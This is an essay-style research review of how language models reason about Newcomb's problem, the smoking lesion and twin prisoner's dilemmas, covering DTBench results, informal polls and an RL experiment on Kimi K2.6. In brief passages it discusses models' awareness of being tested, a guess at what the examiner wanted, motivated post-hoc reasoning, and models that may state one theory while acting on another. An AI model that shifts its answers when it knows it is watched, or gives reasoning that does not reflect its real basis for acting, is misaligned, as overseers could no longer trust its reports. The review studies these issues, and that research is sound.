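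This result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because local capability is hard to measure. With a guessing rate of 40%, a model that understood nothing would answer two questions about a scenario correctly 16% of the time. Global capability would help identify such lucky guesses, so it could improve the prediction even if all models had the same leaning.

Training data is another possible explanation. More capable models may have read more of LessWrong, where one-boxing is the usual view, or may remember it better. Some people who discussed the DTBench results suspect that Anthropic trains on more of this material, and that other companies' models pick up the same views by training on Claude's answers. The models' stated preferences are consistent with LessWrong's influence, because FDT is popular there and has few supporters among academic philosophers. *Kimi likes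 causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each said they preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 trials. But if an OpenAI model states this preference as consistently as an Anthropic one, exposure to LessWrong doesn't obviously explain why the correlation is so much stronger for Anthropic's models.

Another suggestion is that companies increasingly train models in groups, where similar models benefit from cooperating. Anthropic mentions an argument for expecting the opposite in its system card. Many reinforcement learning methods reinforce actions that cause a model to get more reward, which might encourage CDT. Consistent with this, the Kimi post reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 became somewhat more favorable to CDT after training on games that resemble a dilemma against a copy.

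Or more capable models may favour one-boxing because the arguments for it are better, as Slovic and Tversky's idea about understanding would suggest. This explanation will seem natural to anyone who already rejects CDT, but most specialists in decision theory take two boxes, which counts against it. If understanding leads models to one-box and specialists to two-box, something besides understanding must also affect the choice.

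Several of these explanations could be true at once. Anthropic's results on reasoning effort favour those in which the model's reasoning when it chooses affects its choice. But LessWrong could still have an influence, because a model that thinks for longer also has more time to recall its training data.

### Why the score hardly separates EDT from FDT

DTBench's attitude score is the share of a model's answers that match EDT's recommendation. FDT gives the same recommendation on most of the questions, so a high score could come from a model that follows FDT rather than EDT. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it didn't consider theories such as FDT because the dataset requires only basic familiarity with decision theory.

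The commentary also relays Yudkowsky's suggestion that someone could still check for FDT by looking at combinations of answers, such as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He thought models would get a higher attitude score for refusing to smoke, and he guessed that the score was a distorted measure of some other theory. He pointed out that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly.

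DTBench's makers replied to him in the *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discussion that the dataset has very few problems like the smoking lesion, and that the scoring doesn't assume EDT recommends abstaining. The reason is the tickle defence, which holds that if the craving already reveals the lesion, EDT recommends smoking too. The problem then no longer separates EDT from CDT or FDT.

EDT and FDT do disagree on a few of the other questions, where the agent has already learned something about how things turned out. These include XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. Once she is in town, paying gains her nothing, so EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. FDT recommends paying, because travellers with that policy get rescued. People call a theory "updateless" if, like FDT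 here, it recommends the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned her situation.

In these cases, the scoring could make a consistent follower of FDT look like an evidentialist who sometimes wavers. The Kimi post explains that an attitude answer can agree with EDT only, with CDT only, with both or with neither. If the follower of FDT refuses the blackmailer, her answer will agree with CDT only, and if she pays the driver, it will agree with neither.

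### What Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 do when the theories disagree

At maximum effort, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the option they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's option 10 times. Overall, its choices matched what it thought FDT recommended in 100 of the 102 transcripts and matched EDT in 92. Anthropic concludes that "a trend towards FDT agreement" may describe the model better than a trend towards EDT.

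That seems a fair reading, although almost all the evidence for it comes from 12 transcripts. A model choosing at random would have chosen FDT's answer in at least 10 of them only about 2% of the time. But Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends, so it relied on the model's own account. It also looked only at transcripts where the model had brought up FDT or something like it, which are the ones where we would most expect the theory to guide the choice. Anthropic also acknowledges that the answers may partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

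The 12 transcripts are also the best evidence in DTBench about belief in influence. Someone who reads a correlation as a cause would pay the blackmailer to prevent the scandal. Given the letter, paying correlates perfectly with having no scandal, which is the condition that is supposed to trigger Greene and colleagues' causal heuristic. Mythos 5 wrote that paying has no causal effect on the scandal, and it refused. If its reasoning was similar in the other cases where it sided with FDT and CDT, it wasn't simply treating correlations as causes, though that mistake is easy to avoid in a problem it recognises from a famous paper.

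The results for Opus 4.7 give less support to the idea that a model with a high attitude score actually favors FDT. Cooper went through the questions on which its answers did not fully agree with EDT.

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question names EDT | 1 |
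| "Confounded" questions | 16 |

Opus 4.7 departed from EDT on 17 of the unconfounded questions, and on 13 of those it also departed from FDT. An unstated preference for FDT could therefore explain at most four of the 17. One of the 13 is a disguised smoking lesion problem in which, given the tickle defence, EDT and FDT both recommend the equivalent of smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, which lowered its EDT score even though a crude evidentialist would make the same choice, as would someone who thought that smoking caused the lesion.

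A question is confounded if the answer depends on something besides the model's preferred theory. In Cooper's example, a programmer, Alice, asks her AI assistant to check a program that will train an AI agent. The assistant notices that the training will make the agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a committed evidentialist could easily say no too, perhaps because Alice has shown no interest in decision theory or because "must" is too strong a word. Other confounded questions ask whether an argument for one of the theories is good, and people often think an argument is good without accepting its conclusion.

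Cooper thinks Anthropic's published graph for Opus 4.7 probably includes the confounded questions, which would make the model look less evidentialist than it is. Those questions account for nearly half of the 33 departures, so the correlation is worth recalculating without them. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repeats the analysis with newer models and again finds that capability and agreement with EDT rise together. Anthropic doesn't report such results with every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists no section on decision theory, and neither do the later *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

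DTBench's makers are considering a separate score for updatelessness. They argue that relabeling the existing questions wouldn't be enough, because too few of them separate ordinary EDT from updateless EDT. Telling updateless EDT from FDT would be even harder, and one team member knows of no case where the two clearly differ. More questions like XOR blackmail would also help with the causal issue, especially if they used unfamiliar stories, because a model that refuses to pay in a story it has never seen can't be repeating the answer from the 2017 paper.

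## How models' answers change with prizes, wording and problem

Besides writing unfamiliar stories, researchers can check for recall by changing one detail of a famous problem, such as the prize or the wording. So far, people have mostly done this informally, by typing questions into chat windows and comparing a few models' replies.

### Polls on Newcomb's problem

In June 2025, the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked nine models from seven developers, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, though Mistral's model first replied that as an AI it had no preferences, and chose only after the blogger told it to (transcript, *Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?*).

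The question names the problem without describing it, so the models had to recall the rules. OpenAI's o4-mini assumed a predictor more than 99% reliable, and Alibaba's Qwen3 assumed an infallible one. The models also had to recall that the choice doesn't affect what is in the closed box, and a bare answer of "one box" doesn't show whether they did.

Their stated reasons varied. GPT-4o wrote that an inclination to take both boxes is evidence that the closed one is empty, which is the reasoning of evidential decision theory (EDT). Claude Sonnet 4 compared the choice to playing against a perfect copy of itself, which is closer to functional decision theory (FDT). DeepSeek-R1 wrote that one-boxing would "lock in" the favourable prediction. It had just described itself as deterministic, so it may only have meant that an accurate predictor would have foreseen its choice, although the phrase sounds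 like a claim to influence the past.

A LessWrong user ran a similar poll in early 2026 with seven newer models, and all of them took one box. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). The user asked the models for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and an unrelated probability puzzle, with a confidence for each.

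The user acknowledged that the poll was exploratory, with very few samples, and that the word "personal" may have affected the answers. The user was also logged in to Claude and ChatGPT, where saved preferences could have mattered, although anonymous repeats gave about the same results. Claude wrote the summaries of the models' answers. The stated confidences shifted with small changes to the prompt, so they deserve little weight.

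A unanimous poll of seven models, each asked once, is also weak evidence that models always take one box. If each model took one box 90% of the time, all seven would still do so in 48% of such polls. The result does count against an even split of the kind Nozick saw among people, since seven models equally likely to take one box or both would all take one box less than 1% of the time. But models from different developers share much of their training text, so their answers aren't really independent.

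Opper, a company that puts questions to panels of models, got a less uniform result. Ten of its 13 models took one box, while Claude 3 Haiku and two Amazon models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, took both. The three two-boxers are older or less capable models, which fits the link between capability and one-boxing in DTBench. Only Claude 3 Haiku gave the causal argument. Nova Lite assumed a 50% chance of the million whatever it did, and Nova Pro wrote vaguely about balancing risk and security. Neither Nova model seems to have accounted for the predictor's role, so their two-boxing isn't evidence of causal reasoning.

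Opper's prompt described the boxes but left out the rule that nobody can change their contents after the prediction. Claude 3 Haiku added that rule itself. Several models that one-boxed also wrote that the contents were already fixed, but argued that the correlation mattered more. Others blurred the difference between causation and correlation. Qwen 3 Coder 480B described one-boxing as "selecting the timeline" with the million in it. Qwen 3.5 397B wrote that one-boxing "signals to the predictor (or correlates with the prediction)". This treats the two as interchangeable, although a signal that reached the predictor in time to affect the prediction would be a cause and a correlation need not be.

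### Replacing the million with $1,001

A follow-up question in the early 2026 poll was whether the answer would change if the closed box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. The idea came from the writer Brian Tomasik. He suspected that people who are unsure which decision theory is right take one box because they could gain so much more that way, and he suggested shrinking the prize to remove that reason.

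With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected payoffs under EDT are now

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99,
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001 + $1,000 = $1,010.01.

When the clear box holds $1,000, the opaque box holds either $1,001 or nothing, and the predictor is 99% accurate, taking both boxes has an expected payoff about $19 higher under evidential decision theory (EDT). Under EDT, one-boxing is better only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + 1,000/1,001)/2, or about 99.95%. Even with a perfect predictor, one-boxing pays only $1 more.

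Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still chose one, though Gemini became much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when asked again in a new conversation.

DeepSeek did the calculation above, including the 99.95% threshold, and went from 70% confidence in one-boxing to 95% confidence in two-boxing. It compared what one-boxers and two-boxers could expect to find, as an evidentialist would, and the smaller prize changed the result. This was not a conversion to causal decision theory (CDT), which recommends taking both boxes with the original prize too.

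Grok estimated nearly the same payoffs, about $990 for one box and $1,010 for both, and still took one box. The poll's author thought this made Grok more principled, on the grounds that a model that switches must have one-boxed only because expected value happened to favour it. But maximising expected value is the principle behind EDT, and an evidentialist facing a 99% accurate predictor should switch at these payoffs. FDT also recommends switching if the predictor works by modelling the chooser's decision procedure. Grok's answer looks more like a fixed tendency to one-box than an application of either theory.

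Claude's reply is easier to defend. Claude wrote that one-boxing "still wins" because it brings $1,001 instead of $1,000. This is correct if the predictor never errs, and the question didn't say how accurate the predictor was. If the predictor is reliable but can err, the argument leaves out the outcomes where the prediction is wrong, and these determine which choice is better when the prizes are nearly equal. Claude also wrote that two-boxing felt more tempting at the lower prize, but called that feeling a mistake.

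The follow-up question could have encouraged models to stick with one-boxing, because they had already recommended it in the same conversation and the question was worded as "would your answer change". Asking about the $1,001 version in a fresh conversation would avoid this.

The table shows the advantage of one-boxing for several kinds of chooser, with $1,000 in the open box. The last column uses a prize of $5,000, which nobody seems to have tested.

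| Chooser | $1,000,000, p = 0.99 | $1,001, p = 0.99 | $1,001, p = 1 | $5,000, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | +$979,000 | −$19 | +$1 | +$3,900 |
| Causalist who reads accuracy as influence | +$979,000 | −$19 | +$1 | +$3,900 |
| Causalist with a fixed doubt of 1% | +$9,000 | −$990 | −$990 | −$950 |
| Undecided, 10% for EDT | +$97,000 | −$902 | −$900 | −$510 |
| Causalist who accepts the stipulation | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

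If a model still takes one box when the prize is $1,001, that counts against Ninan's small doubt as the explanation, since a causalist would need a belief in influence (q) above 99.9% to make that choice. Switching to two boxes is weaker evidence, because at 99% accuracy every reasoner in the table should take both boxes at that prize. A $5,000 prize would be more useful, because an evidentialist would still favor one box by a wide margin, while a causalist would need a q above 20% to take it.

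But the first two rows of the table are the same at every prize, so a model's answers at different prizes don't show whether it takes the predictor's accuracy to mean that the choice influences the prediction.

### One box, and a cigarette

The poll's author then asked the models for their personal answer to the smoking lesion problem. All six that answered chose to smoke. All but Kimi were very confident, and some mentioned FDT. Qwen again objected to giving a personal answer.

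FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, and the author concluded that the models align most closely with it. Some of them may, but, as with people, the same pair of answers also fits an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence or a causalist who shares Ninan's doubt about the box. The answers mainly rule out a chooser who avoids every act that correlates with bad outcomes.

This kind of mistake is harder to make in the smoking problem, because its usual text states that smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once we know whether someone has the gene. Newcomb's problem usually includes no comparable statement about the predictor's success.

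Recall may be the simplest explanation. Again, the question gave only the problem's name, and philosophers have long used the problem to argue against EDT, on the assumption that smoking is obviously right. A model that has read this literature can give the standard answer without reasoning through the problem. In a disguised smoking lesion problem in DTBench, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining, which supports this explanation, but only weakly, because it is a later model and this was a single question. A better test would give one model both the named and the disguised version many times.

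### Whose view is the model giving?

Most models in these polls were asked about themselves ("would you" in 2025, "personal" in 2026). Results from PhilBench, an online project that tests models' philosophical positions, suggest that this affects their answers. PhilBench compares models' answers to a default prompt with their answers when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about their own position. In a discussion of the DTBench results, PhilBench's author reported that this instruction made a big difference even for the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default and one box when given the instruction.

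Deference to experts would explain the default answer. According to *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, 73% of decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, and 20% towards one-boxing. Two-boxing also led in many fields with no special interest in the problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives 47% to 25% among philosophers of language and 51% to 26% among general philosophers of science. A model that reads the question as asking for the best-supported view in philosophy has good reason to answer "two boxes".

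The switch is striking because Fable 5 preferred FDT, which recommends one-boxing, in all of its trials in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. So a model can consistently endorse a theory and still choose against its recommendation when the question is worded differently.

Someone who tells a model to ignore philosophers presumably expects an answer that philosophers would reject, so the second answer may reflect compliance rather than independent thought. To check, one could ask for the model's own position without mentioning philosophers, or tell it to ignore LessWrong's consensus instead. If Fable 5 then took both boxes, the instruction to ignore philosophers would look like a hint. One would also need to repeat each prompt, since single replies could differ by chance. PhilBench concludes only that some deference goes into the replies, and notes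 that the prompt doesn't test whether Claude is predicting what Anthropic wants.

Deference to philosophers can't explain the general pattern, though. Opper asked impersonally for the best solution, and most of the models still took one box. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a model answering the survey also chose one box, arguing that one should trust the predictor's accuracy.

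The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of models and found that they often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models' answers tend to match the views of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, and that the models favour vegetarianism or veganism more than philosophers do. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) as possible causes. He hesitates to call the answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role or change its answer under pressure.

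The models' vocabulary suggests the influence of LessWrong in particular. In the 2025 poll, GPT-4o and Qwen3 called the predictor "Omega", the usual name on that forum. The blogger was surprised that none of the nine models mentioned FDT, the most popular theory on LessWrong, but this may have been chance variation in sampling. When a reader repeated the question, o4-mini and Gemini mentioned related theories from the forum.

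If models had learned a general way of reasoning from this text, they should apply it to similar problems. The blogger's pilot results suggest that they do so only partly. Fewer models cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy than took one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have nearly the same structure.

The same fact about other people's opinions can lead a model to opposite answers, depending on its opinion of the group. One DTBench question cites a survey of users of the forum LessWrong, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Before any extra training, Kimi K2.6 answered "CDT" in 118 of 997 samples. In just over half of those, its reasoning made hostile remarks about the forum, in one case calling it "a hive mind". In another sample, it argued for EDT on the grounds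 that the majority view of a thoughtful group is evidence.

### Varying how similar the other player is

The nearest thing to an experiment on stated predictor accuracy uses the prisoner's dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, with scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. A model can use this score, like a predictor's record, to judge how closely another decision is likely to match its own.

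When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 27B) cooperated more as the similarity score rose, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, even at 100%. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then went back to defecting at higher scores, a pattern that none of the three decision theories recommends.

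Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that models gave in their written reasoning. As the score rose, models increasingly described the other player as correlated with them or predictable. Their own payoff was an important reason throughout, and the joint payoff was mostly absent, so generosity doesn't seem to explain the cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue that it had no control over the other player, which is the causal argument for defecting.

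Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, then had to decide what happens the rest of the time. Usually they assumed that the other player would defect. In a few cases they assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. Suppose that cooperating means paying one point to give the other player two, as in the Kimi experiment, and let b be the similarity score as a probability. The advantage of cooperating is then

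- 2b − 1 if the other player otherwise defects, so cooperation pays above 50%,
- 4b − 3 if the other player otherwise does the opposite, so cooperation pays above 75%.

These are the Newcomb formulas qB − A and (2p − 1)B − A with A = 1 and B = 2. The more common assumption gives the formula for a causalist who believes in influence. But an evidentialist who expects any mismatched player to defect would get the same formula, so we can't always tell a model's view of causation even from its written calculation.

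Models seem to respond to the mention of similarity itself, as well as to the evidence it provides. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the score in the prompt measured difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise, which none of the three theories would justify if the models knew where the scores came from.

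*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) offers some evidence that correlation still matters more than a sense of kinship. Across more than 200,000 decisions, seven models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. In the same study, identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so a prompt that asks for the rational choice in Newcomb's problem may push some models towards one box and others towards two.

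### The missing test of the no-causation wording

No published experiment seems to have varied the statement that the choice doesn't affect the closed box and measured how language models respond. None seems to have varied the predictor's stated accuracy in Newcomb's problem itself, or whether the prompt lists the outcomes of a wrong prediction. The first gap is serious because changing only the causal statement is the most direct way to find out whether models take it into account.

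Such a test could use four versions of one story. The first would leave out when the closed box was filled, the second would mention that someone sealed it yesterday, and the third would add that nothing the chooser does now can change what is inside. In the fourth, someone would fill the box after seeing the choice. All four would give the same prizes and the same 99% match between choices and contents. An evidentialist should take one box every time. A causalist who accepts what the story says should take both boxes in the second and third versions and one box in the fourth. If a model took one box less often as the story ruled out influence more explicitly, that would suggest that its one-box answers had depended partly on the assumption that the choice could affect the contents.

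The usual prizes would hide much of this effect. Suppose a causalist model starts with a q of 98% and the explicit denial reduces it to 1%. With $1,000,000 in the closed box, the expected value of one-boxing is still $9,000 higher, so the model's choice doesn't change even though it has almost fully accepted the denial. With $5,000 in the closed box, the same change in q would switch its choice to two-boxing. Tests therefore need to vary the prize along with the wording.

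An explicit denial could also change the answer just by emphasizing the causal argument. A control version could emphasize the opposing argument equally, for instance by adding that nearly everyone who took both boxes found the closed one empty. If both sentences moved the choice by similar amounts in opposite directions, the model would probably be responding to emphasis.

Before asking for a choice, half the prompts could ask what happens if the prediction is wrong, since a similar change may have helped lead a majority of people to take both boxes. Models may respond differently. In Opper's poll, Claude Opus 4.6 considered both ways the prediction could be wrong without being asked, calculated expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and took one box.

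The story would have to be unfamiliar, partly to prevent models from repeating a published answer. It would also have to be unfamiliar because, when models recognise a problem, deleting the no-causation sentence from the prompt doesn't stop them from assuming it. When Opper left out the rule that the contents were fixed, for example, Claude 3 Haiku supplied it.

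## Training a model on games against its own copies

Another approach is to change the model and keep the questions the same. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* described an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training prompts never mentioned decision theory, but afterwards Kimi was more likely to favour causal decision theory (CDT) when asked about it. The researchers also published some of Kimi's written reasoning, which includes remarks about whether one copy's choice can affect another's.

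### How the grading rewards defection

Each of the 32 training prompts described a choice between two options. Kimi read that another instance of the same model, with the same weights, was making the same choice from the same prompt. In one story, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. These are the points Kimi receives:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
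| **Kimi cooperates** | +1 | −1 |
| **Kimi defects** | +2 | 0 |

In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 points instead of 2.

Kimi attempted each prompt 16 times at every step of the training. An attempt's grade was the average number of points it would score against the other 15. Suppose 12 of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and four defectors, so its grade is

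(11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47.

A defector faces 12 cooperators and three other defectors, so its grade is

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.

The group's average grade is 0.75. Training makes attempts graded above this average more likely and the others less likely, so Kimi becomes more inclined to defect.

| Cooperators out of 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
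| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A defector always scores 1.13 points more than a cooperator in the same group, even though the average score falls as more players defect. Sixteen cooperators would score 1 each, and sixteen defectors would score 0 each. One commenter on the post thought a training method that lowers a model's score must be badly broken. The reply was that standard methods improve a model's results against a fixed opponent, and by that measure the training worked.

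The same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem. Another commenter imagines a model that takes one box with probability p and receives a reward of 10p − x, where x is 1 if it takes one box on this attempt and 0 if it takes both. The 10p is the predictor's payment, which depends on the model's tendency, and x is the small prize the model gives up by taking one box. All attempts in a group have the same p, so attempts that take both boxes score one point more and training lowers p, even though a model that always took one box would get 9 and a model that never did would get 0.

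In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent that learns the expected reward of each action and favours the best one can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the closed box is full for an agent with a policy of one-boxing, and taking both boxes would then earn more. A ratifiable policy always exists, but Bell and colleagues found cases where a learning agent normally can't reach one. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover Kimi's training, which adjusted the probability of each answer directly.

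A different grading rule could favour cooperation. If the program had graded each attempt on the total points of both players, a cooperator in the group of 12 cooperators and four defectors would have averaged 1.73 and a defector 0.8. The grader's decision theory can also matter. In *Approval-directed agency*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise an overseer's estimate of its action's expected value. The agent's choices then depend on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to make the estimate.

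### What changed in Kimi's answers

After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi to name the correct decision theory without giving it a list of options. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. Its other answers were mostly functional decision theory (FDT) and related theories from LessWrong, and less often evidential decision theory (EDT).

On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, Kimi's answer changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it changed the other way. This is a net shift of about 32% of its EDT-only answers. Only three of the 24 questions were about dilemmas against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, so the effect extended to problems much more like Newcomb's.

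Only three of the 24 were abstract questions, and both answers that moved back to EDT were also on abstract questions. DTBench therefore gives little sign that Kimi's abstract views changed. The evidence for such a change comes mainly from the question about the correct theory and a few others. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a dilemma against a copy, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

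It wasn't obvious that the training would affect which decision theory a model endorses in discussion. Redwood Research's *Reward seekers will probably behave* explains why training reinforces defection against a copy, but adds that a model seeking reward needn't endorse CDT, because it might expect a reward for endorsing EDT.

After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions, which test understanding of the theories, correctly. Any decline was hard to distinguish from chance. The training therefore seems to have changed which theory Kimi favours without reducing its understanding of what EDT recommends.

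The new preference was easy to override, however. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in a dilemma against a copy, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. Its reasoning seems to have led it to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. When told that one-boxing is popular on LessWrong, Kimi favoured CDT in about 25% of samples after training, up from 12% before, but still usually favoured EDT.

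The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple set-up and chose the details to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on games that mirror this dilemma directly. Companies may do much more training with several models at once, but the pressure towards CDT in that training could be weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override it. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in practice. Training a second copy of Kimi on the same stories, but grading it on both players' combined total, would help show how much of the change came from rewarding defection.

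### FDT in 100 of 100 samples

For comparison, the researchers also took 100 samples each from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every answer was FDT, though Fable's answers often included a more general preference for LessWrong-style theories. A true rate of FDT answers below 97% is therefore unlikely for either model, at least with the same wording.

One commenter thought that models favour FDT to please users, since people who bring up an obscure theory usually like it. That seems less likely here, because the question put to Kimi doesn't mention FDT. But asking for a "favorite" decision theory is unusual, and could signal that the user knows the literature. The preference could also come from earlier training. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests that human raters may reward one-boxing answers because they sound thoughtful and cooperative.

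If reinforcement learning favours CDT, it is odd that such heavily trained models prefer FDT. A commenter who helped to develop DTBench thinks this suggests that AI companies aren't yet doing much training of the relevant kind. The companies may also be doing a lot of it but rewarding the whole team. Or the models may endorse FDT only in conversation and act as CDT recommends when rewards are at stake, which a survey of their opinions wouldn't reveal.

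### "Choosing for both"

The post includes Kimi's reasoning about the two vendors from steps 1, 35 and 70 of training. At step 1, Kimi concludes that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does. It then notes that the other vendor has the same weights and is reading the same sheet, and considers whether one output has any causal link to the other. It answers, correctly, that "our outputs are generated independently but from identical inputs". Two sentences later it writes, "So I am effectively choosing for both", and it holds the price.

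At step 35, Kimi still holds. It considers the possibility that its choice "mechanically determines" the other vendor's, but also writes that the other vendor is "not causally downstream" of its decision. At step 70, it slashes, writing that it would have a reason to hold only if its choice could influence the other vendor, "but it's simultaneous, so no".

"Choosing for both" could express a mistaken causal belief. If a model thought its own price card fixed the other one, its belief in influence (q) would be nearly 1, and under CDT it should hold. Training would then have corrected a factual error in a model that already reasoned causally. But Kimi had just described the outputs as independent, and the change in its preferred theory suggests that training changed more than this one belief. Perhaps Kimi acted as if it had an influence it didn't believe in, as Shafir and Tversky suspected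 people do.

The phrase might also be a loose way of describing a correlation. Elsewhere in the same reasoning, Kimi writes that the probability of the other vendor making a given choice "is 1 if I choose X", because of "identical processing". This is the kind of conditional probability EDT uses. The shared weights and prompt are a common cause of both choices, so the correlation doesn't require either vendor to influence the other.

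A third interpretation, FDT, fits the wording best. Kimi writes that "whatever reasoning I follow, they will follow", and concludes that it should commit to the reasoning that leads to holding. It is choosing a way of reasoning for every copy that uses it. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* similarly argues that people can cooperate this way if they share just the part of the mind that makes the decision. Kimi usually calls the idea "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's term, and across its attempts it mentions FDT and related theories more often than EDT. Still, a single transcript supports all three interpretations, and the post gives only one from each stage for this story.

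A follow-up question could help show whether a model believes one card controls the other. Suppose a printing error changes Kimi's card from HOLD to SLASH after Kimi has decided. What does the other card show? A model with that belief should answer SLASH, while an evidentialist or a follower of FDT should answer HOLD, because a printing error has nothing to do with how the other vendor reasoned.

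Four of the 32 training prompts explicitly ruled out causal influence. In a story about rival racing drivers, for example, the prompt stated that Kimi's choice "has no causal impact on the rival's". Comparing cooperation on these prompts with cooperation on the other 28 would begin to test how models respond to such wording. However, the four prompts also stated that the two choices need not be the same, which weakens the correlation between them. All four awarded 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, as did 12 of the other prompts, so the fairest comparison would be with those 12.

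### How far to trust the written reasoning

Kimi's grade depended only on its final choice, so the training strengthened whatever reasoning came before a defection, whether or not that reasoning was sound or had produced the choice. The causal argument at step 70 may therefore be a justification that Kimi learned along with the behaviour. The researchers expect that in some versions of these games, training would make a model's reasoning more "motivated" until the model always defected.

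They found a hint of this in Kimi's hostile remarks about LessWrong. In samples that ended up favouring CDT, Kimi had often begun listing problems with EDT before it wrote anything hostile. The researchers think the hostility followed from the leaning towards CDT, so the insults were probably not Kimi's reason for rejecting EDT.

At step 1, Kimi also wrote that puzzles like this one "are designed to elicit this cooperation". None of the prompts included words like "prisoner" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma. Kimi may have held the price partly because of a guess about what the examiner wanted.

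The transcripts are better evidence of what Kimi can work out than of why it chose as it did. They show that it could recognise that there was no causal link both when it cooperated and when it defected. To test whether its remarks about causation affect the choice, researchers could stop Kimi partway through its reasoning, insert a sentence that affirms or denies the link, and let it continue. If the choice stayed the same whatever they inserted, that would suggest the remarks have little effect on it.

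### Predicting a model by running it again

A language model has better grounds than a person to believe in an accurate predictor, because a developer can give the model's exact prompt to another copy and see what it chooses. Nobody can return a person to the moment before a decision and watch them decide again. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, researchers had to rely on hand movements to predict people's choices and reached 73% accuracy. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* discusses everyday cases of people predicting one another, such as a soldier who will die for a comrade only if he expects the comrade to avenge him, but expresses doubt that people are accurate enough.

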